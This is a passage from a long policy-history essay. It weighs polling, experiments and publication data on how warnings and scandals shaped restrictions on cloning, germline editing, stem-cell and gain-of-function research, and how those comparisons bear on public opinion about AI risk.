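Fox News asked its question three times in four years, and neither answer moved by more than a point. Gallup asked about morality before and after Clonaid claimed a birth, and got almost the same result both times. Dolly may have hardened opinion somewhat, but the 1993 question did not mention people, so the difference between 75 and 87 percent could be due to wording. The ABC poll of February 1997 surveyed 1,122 people, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. That sample is large enough to rule out a chance result but too small to detect a change of a point or two.

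These polls don't show whether the announcements made people care more about cloning. Someone who had always disapproved of it might have started writing to a senator after hearing about Seed, but their answer to the pollster would have stayed the same. With nine in ten already opposed, there was also little room for opposition to grow. Still, the polls make it unlikely that Seed caused the Senate's vote by turning the public against cloning. He gave politicians an occasion to act when they and their voters already opposed it.

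Not everyone who disapproved of cloning wanted a law against it. In 1998, when about nine in ten Americans found reproductive cloning unacceptable, only a little over half told Gallup that the government should ban cloning permanently. Another 27 percent preferred to wait and see, and 16 percent wanted research to continue. In January 2003, just after Clonaid's claim, 86 percent said that cloning to produce a child should be illegal. In a *Los Angeles Times* poll that month, 43 percent opposed any law restricting research into human cloning. The two views are compatible, since a ban on producing a child need not stop the research, but members of Congress could cite whichever figure supported their position.

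Research cloning gave them even more to choose from:

| Date | What the pollster described | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | Cloning to aid research that might find treatments, with no birth intended | 54% | 41% |
| April 2002 | Therapeutic cloning research to produce stem cells for life-threatening diseases | 68% | 26% |
| May 2002 | Cloning human embryos for use in medical research | 34% | 61% |

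Support fell by half in a month when the question mentioned embryos and left out the patients. It is very unlikely that so many people changed their minds in that time. The Pew Research Center found a similar contrast when it surveyed 2,002 adults. They opposed scientific experiments on human cloning by 77 to 17 percent, but among those who had followed the stem-cell issue, half favoured government funding for stem-cell research and 35 percent opposed it.

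The New Atlantis (2008) blamed much of the confusion on pollsters who asked a single yes-or-no question about a subject few people had thought through. A coalition of research supporters could say that seven in ten Americans wanted to end limits on public funding of embryonic stem-cell research, while the Catholic bishops had a poll in which six in ten opposed any such funding.

This helps to explain why Congress passed no law against something that almost everybody disliked. Congress was divided only over cloned embryos, where each side could plausibly claim to speak for the majority. In May 2023, Gallup still found 84 percent opposed to human cloning, and there was still no federal law against it. Public opposition seems to have made it safe for politicians to denounce cloning without putting them at political risk if they left it legal.

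### Polls on germline editing

Americans have never been as hostile to germline editing for medical purposes as to cloning. Pew asked about changing a baby's genetic characteristics in spring 2018, about six months before He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins, and again from October 2019 to March 2020.

| Purpose | 2018: approve / disapprove | 2019–20: approve / disapprove |
|---|---|---|
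| Treat a serious disease present at birth | 72% / 27% | 66% / 30% |
| Reduce the risk of serious disease later in life | 60% / 38% | 57% / 38% |
| Make the baby more intelligent | 19% / 80% | 17% / 80% |

Approval of treating disease fell by six points, possibly because of the scandal. But the two surveys were about a year and a half apart, and Pew referred to an "unborn baby" only in the first. Most people still approved of medical uses after one of the most widely condemned experiments in recent biology.

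The scientists' warnings of 2015 did not turn the public against the technique either. Approval of changing a baby's genes to reduce the risk of serious disease was 46 percent in August 2014 and rose by 14 points over the period in which the two appeals appeared, though it might have risen further without them. In a May 2015 poll, 45 percent favoured a moratorium on human applications, as the scientists did, and 12 percent opposed it. Another 27 percent were undecided but leaned towards a moratorium when pressed, which brought the total in favour to 72 percent, but most people had probably not formed a view.

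In December 2018, a few weeks after He Jiankui's announcement, AP-NORC found that 71 percent favoured changing "an unborn baby's genes" to prevent an incurable disease. Support was 60 percent when the question was about editing the genes of "a developing embryo" for the same purpose. Only 26 percent favoured federal funding for tests on human embryos, and 48 percent opposed it. The House committee that restored the ban on American trials six months later went against majority opinion on using the technique to prevent disease, but not on the research needed to develop it. I doubt its members were following the polling closely, since they had renewed the same rider every year.

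### Experiments with warnings about AI

Polls taken before and after an announcement can't show what would have happened without it. Experiments make it much easier to isolate the effect of a warning, because researchers can assign people at random to read either the warning or something else. Several recent experiments have tested warnings about AI this way.

The largest was *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reported three studies with 10,800 people, 9,300 American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study, which had 3,000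 participants, and by 0.25 points in the third, which had 4,800. The third study also found a rise of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

These effects are small, but people saw only five headlines. Every group remained more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, and there was no consistent sign that talk of extinction distracted them from those harms. Critics have often accused AI companies of using extinction warnings to create such a distraction.

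Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and surveyed them before and after. After reading, participants saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the first opinion had shifted than if it had not, which is very strong evidence of a change but does not mean that the change was large. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about humans losing control of AI, even though such articles usually stress that danger. The main experiment, with 718 other participants, tested whether describing AI in human terms affects opinion, and found little or no immediate effect.

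Opinion shifted more among people at a live event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience at a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe if AI development went ahead unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more. But people who attend a talk on AI risk are not typical of the public, as the initial median of 50 percent suggests, and some may have changed their estimates again soon afterward.

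Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, measured whether warnings make people want restrictions, which the studies above did not. The researchers described AI's existential risk in a fearful tone, a hopeful tone or a mixture of the two. All three versions increased support for regulating AI compared with a control group. The hopeful version increased it most, apparently because it also persuaded people that regulation could work. The fearful version did more to raise people's sense of danger and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in development. If this holds outside an experiment, frightening warnings from people in the field may do more to build support for a halt, and hopeful ones for rules.

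Campaigners have tested which warnings about AI are most likely to get people to act. In October 2025, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers, some of whom work for groups that want to mobilise the public on AI, concluded that campaigners should talk about everyday harms.

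Their method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the lower-ranked message had any effect. The researchers' data on internet searches suggest a similar conclusion. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the public warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Searches are a weak sign of political interest, but the pattern resembles the one in virology, where laboratory accidents in 2014 influenced officials more than three years of argument had.

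### Does it matter who gives the warning?

All the cases in biology involve people talking about their own field, but there is little direct evidence on whether the public listens to insiders more than to anyone else. One experiment varied whether a scientist or a journalist described AI's effects on the environment. Negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies, but the messenger made hardly any difference. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, tested six sources of information, including scientists and AI companies, on 635 Chinese adults. That experiment measured trust in AI and science, fear, and credibility, but not support for restriction.

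Surveys suggest that people who work on AI start with relatively little public trust. ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* reports average trustworthiness scores of 2.97 for AI scientists, 3.62 for climate scientists and about 3.6 for scientists in general. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a five-country survey in which 42 percent of respondents thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that Americans trust university researchers, international bodies and independent journalists, among others, for guidance on AI safety, though one in five trusted nobody.

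People who distrust a company may discount its warning as a sales pitch, or they may find it more believable because it seems to go against the company's interests. None of these experiments compares support for a ban after a developer's warning about its own products with support after the same warning from an outsider.

### American opinion on AI in 2026

Pollsters surveyed Americans repeatedly in September 2026, when leading developers called for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

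Other polls that month found similar results. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Respondents worried even more about people using AI to harm others.

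Americans were already wary of AI before the developers' warnings. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling from 2023 in which about 60 percent supported a six-month pause, not far below the 64 percent who now think development is too fast. Concern about extinction may have grown more. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause it, 30 points below Quinnipiac's figure. However, the pollsters asked different questions, and the experience with cloning polls is a reason not to treat the difference as a measured increase. Isolating the effect of the September statements would require polls that asked the same question shortly before and shortly after them.

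Americans' caution also seems to stop short of support for a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that they want to slow AI development but not stop it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, which is President Trump's stated reason for opposing a slowdown.

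These majorities are smaller than the one against human cloning, but AI already affects people's work, so people may have stronger reasons to act on their opinions. It is less clear whether they will vote based on those opinions. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the subject, while 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent, the largest group, trusted neither party to do a good job.

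## What restrictions did to the research: measured effects

The best measurements concern a restriction much milder than a ban. On 9 August 2001 President Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing lines of human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body, but not on new ones. Starting a new line meant destroying an embryo. Scientists could still do this with private or state money, though a laboratory that also held federal grants had to keep this work physically separate from its federally funded work. The policy lasted until March 2009.

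Formally, this was a concession, because the government had never made grants for such research before. When James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998, he relied on money from the company Geron. But researchers had expected more, because the Clinton administration had invited grant applications in 2000. Mouse cells had also contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them poorly suited to use in treatments.

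### American stem-cell research after 2001

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how much research Americans would have done without the policy. It took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how many later papers cited them each year, separating American authors from foreign ones. It did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, and both had spread abroad at a similar rate, but no government restricted RNA interference. The two fields used such different methods that a stem-cell laboratory was unlikely to switch to RNA interference.

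The control field matters because American science was losing ground to other countries anyway. Suppose, as an invented example, that Americans and foreigners wrote equally many papers in both fields before the policy. Afterwards, Americans write 90 papers on RNA interference for every 100 foreign ones, but only 54 on stem cells. The general trend accounts for the drop to 90. The estimated effect of the policy is the further 40 percent drop, from 90 to 54.

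American output was an estimated 51 percent below the expected level in 2001 and 59 percent below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically significant in 2007.

The 25 leading American research universities lost about a third of their expected output on average and had almost fully recovered soon after 2003. Other American institutions lost 46 percent and recovered only partly. Rich universities could find other money. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Even established scientists found the arrangements a burden. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* quotes Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells, as saying "I'm limiting my effort in this field."

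The American shortfall in 2001 seems too early to be an effect of Bush's policy, which he announced that August. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach print, so most papers published that year must have been under way before then. They suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged scientists, but the election was not settled until December. The result also depends on the control field. When they used other kinds of stem-cell research, the shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They plausibly attribute this to scientists moving between embryonic and other stem-cell research, but some of the decline may have had nothing to do with embryos.

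Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They searched a large database, found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010, and compared the authors' locations with those of researchers in two unrestricted fields.

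| Where the authors worked, 1999–2010 | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constrained policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

(The figures for RNA interference start in 1998.)

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Vakili and colleagues also found that American work lagged at first. But only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells were published worldwide in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so a slow start hardly affects a total that runs to 2010. Furman's group counted every paper that cited the early discoveries, a much larger set that would have included work by people who never handled an embryonic cell. A delay of about three years followed by a recovery would fit both results.

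They differ more on what caused the recovery. Vakili's group emphasises state governments, which provided $250 million in 2007, nearly three times what the NIH spent on this research the following year. Publications rose sharply in states that funded the research early and fell in those that never did, and California alone accounted for 30 percent of the American papers. But the recovery began in 2004, before the first state grants in December 2005, so private donors and foreign partners better explain how it started. Almost 30 percent of American papers on these cells had a foreign co-author, usually from a country with flexible rules.

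The limits on federal money delayed the research, concentrated it in fewer places and changed who paid for it. They had a more lasting effect on the creation of new cell lines, which they targeted, but the American share of that work was only about 6 percent lower than in the field as a whole.

Prohibitions seem to have had a larger effect. Germany produced 4 percent of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 8 percent of those on other stem cells. Italy's shares were 1 percent and 4 percent. Most of the constrained countries had made some or all of this research illegal. Some of the gap probably reflects the public attitudes that produced the laws, since scientists in those countries may already have been less keen to do the work. The field also began only in 1998, so there is no earlier period to compare with.

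### Paused and suspended projects

Counts exist for the other restrictions, but there are no control fields to compare them with. The voluntary halt on recombinant DNA experiments lasted just over seven months, from Berg's press conference in July 1974 to the end of the Asilomar meeting. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so it is hard to say how fully scientists complied. The best-documented breach, involving the rat insulin gene in 1977, violated the later guidelines, not the halt. If Walters was right that Asilomar and the NIH committee delayed the field by two or three years, the rules must have delayed it far more than the halt did.

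When the US government paused funding for some virus research in October 2014, the NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be affected and asked the scientists in charge to check, according to HHS. When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins said that it had halted 21 projects and that the agency had since made exceptions for ten.

Some laboratories continued related work while their projects were halted. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Yoshihiro Kawaoka said his team had been using a system with no live virus to look for mutations that help a bird-flu enzyme work in mammalian cells. Once the pause ended, he planned to propose testing how those mutations affected the virus itself. Postponing the most dangerous step while continuing with a safer one was roughly what critics of such research had been asking for.

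These counts also depend on how officials interpret the definition of gain-of-function research. During the pause, an informal NIH committee advised on which proposals met that definition, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the agency. The NIH decided that EcoHealth's coronavirus work in Wuhan did not meet it. Some of the hybrid viruses made there later proved more harmful to mice carrying human genes.

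In 2025 the NIH instead erred by suspending too many projects. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might meet the new definition of dangerous research, then removed those they judged did not. Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a pause, according to an agency statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The 40 suspensions that summer therefore count projects that might have been dangerous. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, said all 40 had passed peer review and complied with existing safety rules.

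The projects remain paused, and it will take several years of publications to show whether the suspended scientists found other funding, as the stem-cell researchers did. Tuberculosis researchers may find that harder, since most people with the disease cannot pay much for new drugs.

### Cloned and edited children

Nobody has produced verified evidence of a cloned child, before the bans or since. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, and no verified cloned child has appeared there either. Biology explains the early failures better than the bans do, since the technique rarely worked even in sheep. A clinic would also have had to find women willing to risk repeated miscarriages and a sick child. The bans may have deterred some doctors from trying, but nobody can count them.

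Germline editing is different because He Jiankui showed that it could produce live births. CRISPR is cheap and fertility clinics are common, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why no other scientist is known to have repeated his experiment. His prison sentence, the hostility of colleagues and the American rider must account for some of this restraint. So must the unsolved safety problems, which would deter many scientists even where the experiment was legal.

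There is some evidence that work moved abroad. In 2016 the New York fertility doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy after a version of the mitochondrial procedure that the rider blocks in the United States. His team had transferred the embryo in Mexico. Congress had never let the NIH pay for embryo editing, so it is not much of a change that the start-ups that want to do it are private.

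In other fields, practical problems held back the work before the law did. Planktos was short of money, and it was difficult to prove that LSD therapy worked. The July 2026 policy also bars federal funding for mirror life, according to Huxiu. A mirror bacterium may be decades away even without the ban, so if none appears in the next few years, that will be almost no evidence of whether the ban works.

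### Marchant and Pope's case against forbidding science

In 2009 Gary Marchant, a law professor, and Lynda Pope argued that legal bans on research tend to be ineffective or to backfire, and that governments should reserve them for the most extreme risks. One reason they gave was that bans are hard to enforce, because scientists can move to a country that allows the work and a government cannot easily check what a private laboratory is doing.

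The stem-cell figures support the claim that restrictions move research to other countries, since countries with flexible rules had a much larger share of this field than of others. But they also show that research shrank where it was restricted. Whether such a ban has failed depends on what its supporters wanted. German legislators who did not want embryos destroyed in Germany largely succeeded, even though the ban did not prevent the knowledge from existing. A ban on research into a pathogen that could escape and cross borders would be of little use unless it kept the knowledge from being developed anywhere.

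Marchant and Pope also thought legislators were bad at defining science. After Dolly, legislators in at least 26 American states introduced cloning bills that contained at least 14 definitions of cloning. Bills in five states seemed to outlaw identical twins but not nuclear transfer, the method that produced Dolly. The suspended tuberculosis grants suggest that this problem extends beyond legislatures. The definition in that case came from an executive order, and agency officials who could have applied it narrowly were told not to.

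The evidence better supports their claim that laws can long outlast the reasons for them. In 1958 Congress prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals do so at very high doses, but Congress did not change the law until 1996. Bush's stem-cell policy was a presidential decision, and his successor reversed it within two months of taking office. But Congress's ban on funding research that destroys embryos, which it renews every year, has outlasted that policy.

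They also objected that nobody can predict which discoveries a ban will prevent. This is probably true, but counting papers cannot test it. Furman's method can estimate how many papers the restrictions prevented, but not whether any of them would have led to a treatment.

Marchant and Pope preferred professional codes, voluntary standards and limits on publication instead of bans. They argued that scientists would respect such codes at least as well as laws, because a researcher can escape a law by moving abroad but can't escape a damaged reputation. Compliance with the recombinant DNA guidelines is good evidence for this, although the NIH could also withdraw grants. He Jiankui's case is evidence against it, because he ignored his colleagues' objections and a rule that carried no criminal penalty. China has since added a prison term, and no second case is known there, but one offender is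 too few to show whether the threat of prison works better.

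## Which factors separated prohibition, moratorium and regulation

No single factor separates the fields that governments prohibited from those they paused or regulated. Each usual explanation fits some of the eight cases below but fails in at least one. Some table entries briefly summarize long disputes, and the rows for cloning and germline editing combine countries that made different choices.

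| Case | Publicity | Objection | Did later evidence lower the fear? | Who stood to profit | Body able to regulate | Researchers united? | Accident or named offender | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Warning | Mostly physical harm | Yes | Universities and new biotechnology firms | NIH, over its grant holders | Mostly, with prominent dissenters | No known harm | Voluntary pause, then workable regulation |
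| Reproductive cloning | Announcements | Harm and the act itself | No | A few fertility doctors and companies | British licensing authority; the FDA claimed power in the US | Yes, against cloning a child | Seed, Antinori, Clonaid | Prohibition in many countries, but no US federal law |
| Gain-of-function virology | Announcement, then critics' warnings | Physical harm | No; Covid-19 raised it | No large industry | NIH | No | Laboratory accidents in 2014; suspicion about Wuhan | Pauses, regulation, then a US funding bar |
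| Germline editing | Warnings, then an announcement | Harm and the act itself | Not so far | Start-ups | Varies; Congress stops the FDA from acting | Against births for now, but not on a moratorium | He Jiankui | Prohibition in most countries with a policy, often before the publicity |
| British embryo research | Announcement of a birth, then a campaign | The act itself | Evidence could not settle it | Patients and fertility clinics | Voluntary body from 1985, then a statutory one | Largely | None | Workable regulation |
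| Ocean fertilisation | Announcement | Physical harm, and dislike of carbon credits | No | Sellers of carbon credits | Parties to the London treaties | No | Planktos | Non-binding moratorium, with research allowed |
| LSD therapy | Promotion by Leary | Harm and recreational use | No | Sandoz, until 1966 | FDA | No | Thalidomide; Leary | Stricter trials, then prohibition with exceptions for research |
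| Mirror life | Warning | Physical harm | Too early to say | Possibly drug makers | None designed for it | Largely | None | Informal restraint and a US funding bar |

### Danger, morality and new evidence

Whether people thought research was dangerous or immoral is a poor predictor of how governments responded. Fear of physical harm led to workable regulation of recombinant DNA, and moral objection contributed to the laws against reproductive cloning. But the British Parliament allowed embryo research under licence despite protests that it was inherently wrong, and the US government stopped funding dangerous gain-of-function research even though critics objected almost entirely on safety grounds.

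Comparing recombinant DNA with gain-of-function research is a better test of the effect of evidence, because in both cases people feared an escape from a laboratory. Biologists calmed the fear about recombinant DNA by arguing that laboratory *E. coli* was unlikely to become dangerous. Virologists could not make that argument, because a successful gain-of-function experiment produces the property that people fear. They could only offer reassurance about the laboratory.

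A clean safety record alone would not have shown that research in either field was safe. If no harm occurs in *n* independent trials, the chance of harm per trial could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. The 250 or so harmless studies that Berg cited in 1978 therefore could not rule out a risk of 1.2 percent per study, and the record was reassuring only alongside the arguments about *E. coli*. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated much smaller risks for gain-of-function research, and laboratories would need between 3,000 and 30,000 years of such work without a pandemic to rule those out by experience alone.

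Regulation did not always depend on reassuring evidence, though. The House of Commons reversed its position on embryo research between 1985 and 1990, although scientists learned nothing in that time that could show whether an embryo deserves protection.

### Patients, regulators and agreement among researchers

British embryo research had patients who could plausibly claim to benefit and scientists organised to speak for them. Reproductive cloning had neither, and the main scientific societies disowned the people who wanted to attempt it. But by the decisive vote the embryo researchers could also point to pregnancies from tested embryos, so we can't tell from this comparison how their campaign would have done without those pregnancies.

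Patients and a campaign were not enough in Washington, where the House voted twice to outlaw research cloning even though it had both. Germany, where families had the same inherited diseases as in Britain, is an even clearer counterexample. *In the democracies of DNA* (2005), by the Harvard science-policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff, describes a German law passed in 1990, the same year as the British Act. The law forbade doctors to create more embryos than they would implant, with a maximum of three, and ruled out testing embryos for genetic disease.

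An existing regulator gives politicians an alternative to a ban, and this seems to have helped recombinant DNA research. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) points out that the NIH was not an obvious choice, because it had no legal power to regulate, had too few staff to check compliance, and was funding the research it would supervise. But it knew the science better than any other federal agency, and researchers trusted it. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, revived a dormant advisory committee and gave it 20 members, including two college students, a judge and Robert Sinsheimer, a well-known critic of the research. The NIH published a reply to each public comment.

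The NIH had the same conflict of interest when it later supervised gain-of-function research, and the result was a funding bar. By then it had decades of experience, but the public saw little of how it judged its own projects. Perhaps the NIH kept its authority in the 1970s because outsiders could watch it work. It was also lucky that nothing went badly wrong.

Virologists argued with one another in public for a decade, whereas the molecular biologists left Asilomar with a joint statement. That agreement depended partly on who attended. The immunologist Niels Jerne, who firmly believed in the independence of science, missed the meeting, apparently because he was ill. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* suggests that, had he attended, he might have strengthened the opponents of the pause and made the scientists appear less united.

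A field can be prohibited even when its researchers agree with one another. Scientists came closest to unanimity in opposing the cloning of a child, and many governments prohibited it. Agreement among researchers probably helps whichever proposal they agree on, although in this case the US Congress did not pass even a narrow ban.

### Warnings, announcements and accidents

Warnings look safer for a field than announcements, though this may depend more on who issues them and when than on the form of the statement. Scientists kept some control over events after the warnings about recombinant DNA and mirror life, whereas Seed, Antinori and Planktos alarmed officials who had no reason to trust them. People who issue warnings are often senior scientists who can hold back their own work, and they usually speak before anyone has done the frightening experiment.

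There are good counterexamples on both sides. Scientists' warnings about germline editing in 2015 did not prevent the budget rider, which is among the most rigid American rules. The birth of Louise Brown was as startling as any announcement in these cases, but Britain had a licensing system twelve years later.

Peterson reports that some commentators think scientists could repeat Asilomar if the field were new, few researchers were involved and nobody yet had a commercial interest in it. Mirror life nearly meets these conditions. Even recombinant DNA did not fully meet them, since Stanford applied for a patent on it during the pause.

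Accidents and scandals give officials a reason to act that years of argument may not. He Jiankui's experiment probably explains China's new crime, and the laboratory accidents of 2014 explain the timing of the American funding pause. Yet Britain chose to regulate recombinant DNA research rather than ban it permanently, soon after a fatal laboratory accident. In March 1973 smallpox virus from a London laboratory infected a visiting technician, who passed it on, and two people died. According to Peterson, the incident made public support for the 1974 pause stronger in Britain than in the United States, and the Medical Research Council effectively banned the experiments on Berg's list. Britain then had an expert group review experiments case by case. Unlike the NIH, the British authorities could enforce their rules against companies as well as universities.

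### Three explanations: interests, agendas and national cultures

The historian Susan Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that social interests, including those of governments, corporations, scientists and parts of the public, settled the recombinant DNA dispute although nobody had resolved the technical problems. In her comparison of Britain and the United States, the two countries' policies differed from 1976 to 1978, largely because trade unionists representing laboratory workers sat on the British advisory group. The policies converged after the fear of falling behind foreign competitors overcame the unionists' reservations.

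The chronology in Cassata and de Chadarevian gives this argument considerable support. In 1974, some European biologists suspected the Americans of asking everyone else to stop while they kept exploring their own results. By late 1977, the Americans had to worry about falling behind. French authorities had approved an experiment with virus DNA in a P3 laboratory, when American rules required P4. In December, John Tooze of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) told an NIH hearing that the American rules were too strict, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies still barred in the United States.

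The following month, American and European virologists met in England and concluded that copying a virus's genes in bacteria was no riskier than working with the virus itself. The NIH adopted their recommendations, with a few changes, that December. EMBO had meanwhile organised its own test of the danger, partly in the hope of loosening the rules. Researchers joined DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, to other DNA and measured how well it infected mouse cells. No combination was as infective as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less so. But EMBO's committee cited these results in 1980, more than a year after the NIH had relaxed its guidelines.

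The order of events therefore supports Wright, though not completely. The virologists had given scientific reasons for their conclusion, and the experiment supported it. If the results had contradicted it, the NIH could hardly have kept the looser rules. Competition gave scientists a strong motive to look for reassuring evidence, but it didn't guarantee that they would find any.

Wright's explanation is harder to apply to other fields. No company needed gain-of-function experiments to make a product, which may be one reason the research had so few powerful defenders. Commercial interests can also favour restriction, as when developers of other gene-editing treatments asked for a halt to germline editing. Wright's list of interests is so broad that it is hard to think of an outcome it would rule out.

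Sheldon Krimsky paid more attention to who defined the dispute. His *Genetic Alchemy*, a social history of the controversy, draws on his time on the Cambridge review board and the NIH's advisory committee, according to the bookseller Valore. A reviewer quoted by the bookseller Powell's admired his use of formal logic to examine what participants said in speeches, letters and testimony.

Peterson uses Krimsky's research to describe how the Asilomar organisers chose their guests. They invited Jonathan Beckwith, who could not come, but turned down the younger member of Science for the People he suggested instead. Berg and Baltimore believed they had also invited Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who had taken positions on social questions, but King said they had not. The organisers also kept human genetic engineering off the agenda, but the subject soon came back. Yi recounts that protesters at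 a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977 chanted "we will not be cloned".

If Krimsky's emphasis is right, recombinant DNA research ended up being regulated partly because scientists had limited the debate to questions that experiments could answer. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) describes a broader public debate in West Germany, which mixed gene splicing with cloning, embryo research and IVF. Molecular biologists complained that this distorted the issue. Safety tests on bacteria could do little to settle such a debate. But British politicians argued openly about the moral standing of embryos and still reached a workable law, so a narrow debate cannot be essential to regulation.

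Krimsky and Wright agree that the organisers narrowed the question. Wright also asks whose interests this served, while Krimsky seems more open to the possibility that some arguments prevailed because they were better.

Jasanoff is harder to reconcile with Wright, whose two countries converge under economic pressure. Jasanoff finds lasting differences between the United States, Britain and Germany. Americans tend to let new things be tried out in the market and leave complaints to the courts. The British pass a general law and let expert bodies decide particular cases, while Germans prefer strict laws that leave little to anyone's discretion. The British and German embryo laws of 1990 fit this pattern very well.

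Wright and Jasanoff may both be right about the cases they know best. Countries that hope to sell the same drugs have a strong reason to match one another's laboratory rules, but less reason to agree about embryos. Even Germany made some allowance for foreign competition, or at least for foreign research, when its parliament in 2002 let scientists import embryonic stem cells that laboratories abroad had made before a fixed date.

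National culture does not easily explain every case. The United States favours innovation, yet President Bush limited stem-cell research, which Jasanoff attributes to electoral calculation. Britain accepted embryo research but turned against genetically modified food after 1996, when the public learned that government advisers had wrongly predicted that "mad cow" disease would not spread to people and had concealed their uncertainty. Jasanoff sees the same British reliance on experts in both cases. That is plausible, but it means that a scandal can reverse a country's attitude to a technology without changing its political culture. The NIH may have suffered a similar loss of trust after the suspicions about Wuhan.

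National institutions help explain the form restrictions take. The US government restricted recombinant DNA, stem-cell and gain-of-function research mainly by attaching conditions to public money, and left most private work alone, though it did not take this approach with LSD.

Brandt questions Jasanoff's earlier account of the German debate, in which it gained momentum more slowly than the American one and then drew on particular national memories. Brandt agrees that the debate became unusually intense but traces it to the 1960s, when German scientists, philosophers and sociologists were already attacking the ideas of American scientists such as the geneticist Hermann Muller. In 1957 Muller had predicted in the *New York Times* that people would one day produce children genetically identical to a chosen person by transferring a cell nucleus into an egg. His German critics saw such ideas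 as a continuation of Nazi eugenics. The law of 1990 came decades later, so any link is indirect, but scientists' own promises may have helped to form the culture that Jasanoff uses to explain German caution.

### What starts a restriction and what makes it last

Publicity explains why a restriction began much better than why it lasted. Planktos and Seed both prompted officials to act, but the rules on ocean fertilization and human cloning don't depend on anyone remembering either of them. Turkey joined the European ban on cloning as late as 2017.

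How long a restriction lasts depends heavily on who has to act to end it. President Obama could lift Bush's stem-cell limits by himself. The rider on embryo editing is harder to remove, even though it expires with every budget, because a legislator who wants it gone has to start a fight over embryos, while keeping it only requires copying last year's text.

A restriction is also easier to end when people know what would satisfy its supporters. Berg's group asked for a pause until scientists had met and assessed the hazards, and the meeting took place within eight months. Germline editing is supposed to wait for "broad societal consensus", and no one can say when that has been reached. At Asilomar, according to Peterson, some scientists were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous because they feared that the pause would become a permanent ban. Berg later recalled that the debate turned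 when someone suggested grading experiments by risk. The participants could then keep the halt for a few experiments and lift it for the rest.

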